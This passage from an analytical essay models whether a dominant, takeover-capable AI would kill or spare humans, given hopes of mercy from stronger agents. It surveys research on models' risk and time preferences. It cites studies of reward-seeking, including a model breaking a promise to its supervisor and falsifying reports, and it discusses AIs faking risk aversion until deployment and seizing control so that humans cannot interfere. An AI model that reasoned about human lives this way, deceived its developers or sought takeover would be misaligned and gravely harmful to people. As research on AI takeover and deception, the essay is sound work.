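This comparison of motivations assumes that every AI faces the same circumstances. Demotion, if it happens, comes a century after the AI takes over, and sparing humans delays its expansion by a month. A merciful stronger agent would leave the demoted AI a millionth of all resources, or about 20,000 galaxies, but an AI that had killed everyone could expect no mercy. Living humans add a danger h of one in a billion, a level that Christiano thought guards could easily achieve.

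If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, the full test is

(p + h)·D·q·u(s) > h·D + [1 − u(1 − c)].

The left side is what the hope of mercy is worth to the AI. The right side is what it loses through the added danger and the delay. Solving for q gives the smallest responsiveness at which each AI would spare humans. The last two columns show what it would do if q were 10% and if q were a thousand times smaller:

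| Kind of AI | Utility | p | D | c | Smallest q | At q = 10% | At q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Linear | 10% | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1% | Spares | Kills |
| Soon satisfied | Full with a small part of the solar system | 10% | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | One in 100 million | Spares | Spares |
| Seeks survival or reward | Full as long as it keeps running | 10% | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | One in 100 million | Spares | Spares |
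| Large but finite task | Linear up to a tenth of everything, then flat | 10% | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% | Spares | Kills |
| Cares only about the near future | Linear | 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | None is enough | Kills | Kills |
| Mixed, human-like values | Half soon satisfied, half linear | 10% | 0.37 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% | Spares | Kills |
| Indifferent to its own rank | Linear | 1% | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.2% | Kills | Kills |

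The AI that cares only about the near future discounts the future at 10% a year, and the one with mixed values discounts it at 1%. The others don't discount it at all.

The maximizer needs a responsiveness of 1% to spare humans, almost entirely because of the danger they pose, which matters 60 times as much to it as the month's delay. Its choice also depends on how generous the stronger agent would be. A responsiveness of one in 20 million would be enough if the maximizer could expect to keep a fifth of everything, but if it could expect to keep only a billionth, it would kill humans whatever the responsiveness.

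Some maximizers might act as if they were easier to satisfy. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considered AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI prefers it to a 10% chance of everything. If n is about as many as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the gamble. But if n is vastly larger, the AI may bet everything on the tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to far more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and having a thousand times the resources may not make the experiments a thousand times as likely to succeed. If a millionth of everything gave such an AI half the chance of success that everything would, a responsiveness of one in 50 million would be enough for it to spare humans.

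An easily satisfied AI and one that seeks survival need the same tiny responsiveness, because a millionth of everything is as good to them as the whole. For the survival seeker, this assumes that giving up a small share of its resources raises its danger by no more than that share. The required responsiveness stays this low only with good guards. If living humans added a danger of one in 100,000 instead of one in a billion, each AI would need a responsiveness of 0.01%. An AI that seeks reward also needs the stronger agent to let the reward continue, since being kept running without it would be worthless to it.

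The AI with a finite task values each step toward completing it. If it valued only the finished task, and finishing took a tenth of everything, a millionth of everything would be useless to it and no amount of responsiveness would be enough. The prospect of demotion after a century would not restrain an AI while it worked on a task it expected to finish in 50 years. Once it had finished, it would have no more use for the resources that humans occupy.

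An AI that cares only about the near future falls far short of the conditions. Even if a millionth of everything satisfied it completely, it would refuse to wait a month in exchange for guaranteed mercy a century later. But an AI with a short enough horizon might never take over. Salamon pointed out that an AI concerned only with the next second's reward would not plan an escape that took several seconds. She expected such an AI to be hard to build, because it might tamper with the clock that defined its horizon.

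For the AI with mixed values, raising the discount rate from 1% to 2% a year raises the responsiveness it needs from 2.3% to 12%. If it did not discount the future at all, it would need a responsiveness of only one in 50 million.

The last AI wants its goals achieved and doesn't mind who achieves them, so it loses nothing by handing over power to a more capable successor that shares them. The table assumes that nine-tenths of its risk of losing power comes from such successors, leaving a 1% chance that an agent with different goals takes over. This AI narrowly fails the test at a responsiveness of 10%. If every agent that might overtake it shared its goals, it would have no reason to want mercy.

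Three of the seven AIs change their choice when q falls from 10% to 0.01%: the maximizer, the one with a finite task and the one with mixed values. Nobody can estimate q to within a factor of a thousand, so the demotion argument can't predict what these three would do. If q were zero, all seven would have a selfish reason to kill humans, because sparing them would bring no benefit to offset even a one-in-a-billion danger.

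### How current models treat risk

No existing model is dominant, but researchers have begun to measure how models choose between gambles. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investments, each with an average return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Each model had to answer with a single letter. When the researchers had access to a model's internal workings, they read the strength of each preference directly instead of inferring it from repeated answers.

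All twelve models were risk-averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. The paper estimates that the least risk-averse model would choose an average return of 9% with a standard deviation of 30% over an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, while the most risk-averse would choose the 5% return.

The models almost never had circular preferences, and when one option was better in every respect, they consistently chose it. But irrelevant details affected how strongly they preferred one option to another. Even when both investments were identical, most models favored one position on the list. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse also changed their odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A dominant AI whose preferences shifted like this could change its mind about a close decision because of how someone had described it.

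Training models to be helpful and harmless also seems to make them more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that a 10% higher score on ethics went with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk. But Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with human subjects and found that models trained to reason at length respond to gambles differently from those trained mainly for conversation.

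These results mildly support the demotion argument, since risk aversion usually makes mercy more valuable. But a model's aversion to volatile investments is weak evidence of how it would value a galaxy, because an AI could dislike uncertain returns and still want all the resources it could reach.

### How current models treat delay

Psychologists often measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) put one such questionnaire to several models. It estimates a number k, where a reward t days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + kt. A higher k means less patience:

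| Who answered | k | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

The models look far more patient than people. Three of them have the same k, probably because the questionnaire distinguishes only a few levels of patience. When the researchers told the Qwen models to answer as heroin users, k rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between the human groups.

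But the demotion argument requires far more patience than the models show. With a k of 0.0016, a benefit a century away keeps about 1.7% of its value, compared with 37% at a discount rate of 1% a year. An AI that really discounted the future this way would give little weight to rivals who might appear in a hundred years and almost none to aliens.

These answers probably do not reveal a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises and the delay shrinks. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not do so consistently. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts could also change a model's patience. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt described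 someone who cared about the future. Models that handled such prompts correctly tended to favor the future when they answered as AIs making their own decisions.

When a model plays a character, its questionnaire answers may reflect what that character would choose. The discount rate that matters for a dominant AI is the one that guides its actions when nobody has assigned it a role, and no questionnaire has measured that rate.

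### Models that seek reward

A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI looked more directly at what motivates a model. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both motivations produce the same behavior.

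To tell these motivations apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so neither copy could imitate an example.

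The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was also more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded in a test about falsifying reports.

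This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its judge rewards, but weak evidence about what the model would want over centuries. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Almost any AI in the table could therefore break the same promise. A model that wants a high score on its current task resembles the AI that cares only about the near future, and one that wants to be rewarded forever resembles the survival seeker. A maximizer might please its grader to avoid being modified.

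The study shows that a model's good behavior can depend heavily on its beliefs about a judge. A dominant AI with this trait might spare humans if it believed a stronger agent would reward mercy, and kill them if it came to believe the opposite. But it would first have to see the stronger agent as a judge, and a habit learned from code graders might not carry over to such an agent.

### Training an AI to be easily satisfied

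If the motivations that training happens to produce are unreliable, developers could try to choose an AI's motivations themselves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to have the utility function behind its $394 example, which nearly reaches its maximum after a few hundred dollars. A dominant AI with that function would resemble the soon-satisfied AI in the table.

Developers can safely train a model only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on such gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes, in which it could cooperate for a likely but modest payment or try for a less likely but immense prize.

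Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. This is striking because the same model was risk-averse in Buchanan and Foster's investment test, though it was the least risk-averse of the twelve. A slight dislike of volatile returns clearly doesn't amount to being satisfied with a modest payment. Training raised the rate considerably:

| Training method | Safe choices, conference abstract | Safe choices, July 2026 paper |
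|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45% | about 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | 65% | 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are tied | 67% | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 46% | 52% |

The conference abstract describes mixed results for another method, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers. This method reached 39% in the later paper. Other small models gave similar results.

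What the model learned therefore carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, which is more than a skeptic might have expected. But Zhang and colleagues don't consider the result consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Killing humans would be permanent, so if a dominant AI had to decide whether to do it on ten independent occasions, with a 70% chance of choosing the safe option each time, humans would have only about a 3% chance of surviving all ten.

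The test also differs from a dominant AI's situation. The model answered questions about imaginary prizes, which may not reveal what it would do with real power. It also chose whether to gamble on winning, whereas a dominant AI has already won and would have to judge whether keeping a small amount after defeat is worth nearly as much as what it has now. A model that had adopted the utility function would judge that it is, but one that had only learned to pick the less risky option on a list might not.

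A later experiment tried to teach the attitude without such lists. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the intended utility function. They then trained four models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. The training used open-ended situations, such as personal finance and responding to emergencies, and left out the two-option gambles of the main test.

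This worked well on Google's two Gemma models and less well on two Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the form of the test, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90–95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on Zhang and colleagues' questions. It worked better to describe the model as a certain kind of agent than to give it procedures to follow. One Gemma model became too cautious and refused gambles it should have taken under the intended utility function.

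The training also had two side effects that bear on the demotion argument. First, all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more. That wouldn't matter to an already satisfied AI, but in the example with mixed values, impatience can quickly cancel the benefit of limited wants. Second, the models agreed somewhat less with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Dhoot and colleagues considered this shift suitable for risk-averse agents. Training that makes mercy more valuable to an AI could therefore also make it care less about the future and treat its own mercy as weaker evidence that similar agents will be merciful.

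*Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that an AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake risk aversion, giving the desired answers until developers deployed it and then rebelling. The authors hope to instill risk aversion before an AI understands its situation well enough to do this. They point to an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples and could then describe itself as risk-averse.

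### Whether limited wants would last

Even if training succeeded, the AI might later change itself to want more or build a successor that wants more, as Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that accepts any plan with a good enough expected result could choose to build a maximizer to serve it, and the maximizer would secure that result and then take everything else. Yudkowsky compared this to a lazy person who finds that the easiest course is to create servants who aren't lazy.

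He also gave a simpler reason to expect ambitious AIs. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training on harder problems tends to produce more persistent systems, and solving harder problems is always more profitable. So even if most AIs wanted little, somebody would eventually build one that wanted more.

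*Risk-Averse AIs* defends the stability of a different kind of agent, one that maximizes expected utility instead of stopping at "good enough". The paper's recommended utility function has a ceiling. An AI with this function has consistent preferences, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look good but together leave it worse off. It therefore has no obvious reason to want different preferences.

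An AI with the recommended function would also stay cautious when it faced many independent bets. Someone who refuses one favorable bet may accept a thousand of them, because gains and losses tend to even out. An AI with a different function might ignore risk for this reason if it expected to make many similar choices, or had many copies making them. Under the recommended function, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the AI, and ten independent chances are worth exactly ten times as much, so it would still prefer $40 for each of them.

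The two arguments are compatible. Yudkowsky's lazy AI has no objection to a successor with unlimited wants, while the AI that *Risk-Averse AIs* describes would object if the successor might gamble away what the AI already had. But an AI with stable preferences may still do harm. Even when its utility is very close to the maximum, it can gain a little by making its position safer, and it might take resources for that purpose or build a powerful successor with the same utility function to guard them.

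*Risk-Averse AIs* considers a related danger. Suppose an AI cares about how many paperclips the whole world will ever contain. Human activity makes that number harder to predict, which gives a risk-averse AI a reason to take over. The paper finds this effect small enough that humans could offset it by paying the AI slightly more. Nobody would be paying a dominant AI, so its hope of mercy would have to offset this effect instead.

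One critic of the proposal raised a similar concern, arguing that the safest course for a strong enough AI would be to take over decisively so that humans could never interfere with its goals. Supporters replied that the AI would prefer a more likely payment to a less likely takeover, but the paper itself acknowledges that this reasoning fails once takeover is nearly certain. Another critic suggested that a risk-averse AI might then wait until it was sure of winning. If so, the AI that eventually became dominant could have limited wants, and the demotion argument would apply to it better than to most AIs.

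Another critic asked why developers who didn't know how to stop a superintelligence from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips would know how to make it want paperclips in a risk-averse way. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers that risk aversion is an easier target. Trainers can calculate which gamble the AI should choose, whereas it is often hard to tell whether an AI has followed complicated instructions. Many degrees of risk aversion would also be good enough. A further worry was that the AI might become too cautious even to accept a deal, and so never reveal its real goals.

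Yudkowsky points out that a single open-ended want is enough to make an AI take all the sunlight. This is a strong objection to the hope that an AI will leave Earth alone merely because it has enough, but a much weaker objection to the demotion argument. Suppose 99% of a perfectly patient AI's utility comes from wants it can soon satisfy, and 1% from an open-ended want. The open-ended want gives it a reason to take Earth, but doing so would put the utility from its other wants at risk. Under the table's assumptions, it would spare humans if q were above about one in 100 million, which is almost the same threshold as for an AI with no open-ended want.

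An AI's present behavior may not reveal what it wants. Yudkowsky noted that an easygoing person who shows no interest in ruling the universe has never had the chance to do so. No model that researchers have tested has had that chance either.

### Calculation and care

All seven AIs in the table spare humans only as a means to something else. An AI could instead care whether humans live. Let v be the value it places on their survival, measured on the same scale as its other wants. Even without any hope of mercy, it will spare them if v is larger than the right side of the test. That means v would have to exceed about 0.04% of the value of having everything for the AI with mixed values, and about a billionth for the maximizer. Neither figure depends on whether a stronger agent exists or what it would reward.

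An AI's care for humans and its hope of mercy can together give it enough reason to protect them. At a responsiveness of 0.01%, the hope of mercy gives the maximizer only about a hundredth of the reason it needs, and a preference for human survival worth a billionth of everything would supply the rest. If its care is strong enough by itself, the AI doesn't need to estimate q.

An AI that relies on calculation has to keep updating its estimates. Suppose the maximizer begins with a responsiveness of 10% when it needs only 1%. It spends a few decades searching other galaxies with ever larger telescopes, finds no sign of anyone, and lowers its estimated chance of demotion from 10% to 0.5%. The responsiveness it needs rises to 20%, so it now has a reason to kill the people it has been protecting. Humans did nothing to cause this, and they may not know that the estimate has changed.

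Such changes are especially dangerous because the AI can reconsider sparing humans at any time but cannot undo killing them. If there were a 1% chance in each century that its estimates would fall below the threshold, humans would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. An AI that bound itself to sparing humans early on, as Matolcsi's offer requires, would avoid this problem, but it would need a reason to do so while its estimates were still above the threshold.

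Because human deaths would be hard to undo, a calculating AI that is unsure whether stronger agents reward mercy also has some reason to keep humans alive while it finds out. This reason lasts only while the AI expects to learn something that might affect its decision. An AI that could store enough information to recreate people later might not regard killing them as irreversible.

An AI's care for humans can also fail. The AI might build a successor that doesn't care about them, or it might care about them in a way they would hate. But new information about distant galaxies would not normally make it stop caring, just as parents don't stop feeding a child when they learn that no one will reward them for it.

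As long as its estimates favor mercy, an AI that protects the weak out of calculation may behave just like one that cares about them. Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a way to tell the two apart before an AI becomes dominant, since they note that it could measure dispositions other than reward-seeking. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that stronger agents reward protection of the weak and another to believe that they punish it, then compare how the copies treat weaker agents in a simulated world. If only the first copy protected them, its kindness would depend on the expected reward. If both did, that would be some evidence of care, provided that the beliefs had taken hold and the model didn't recognize the test.
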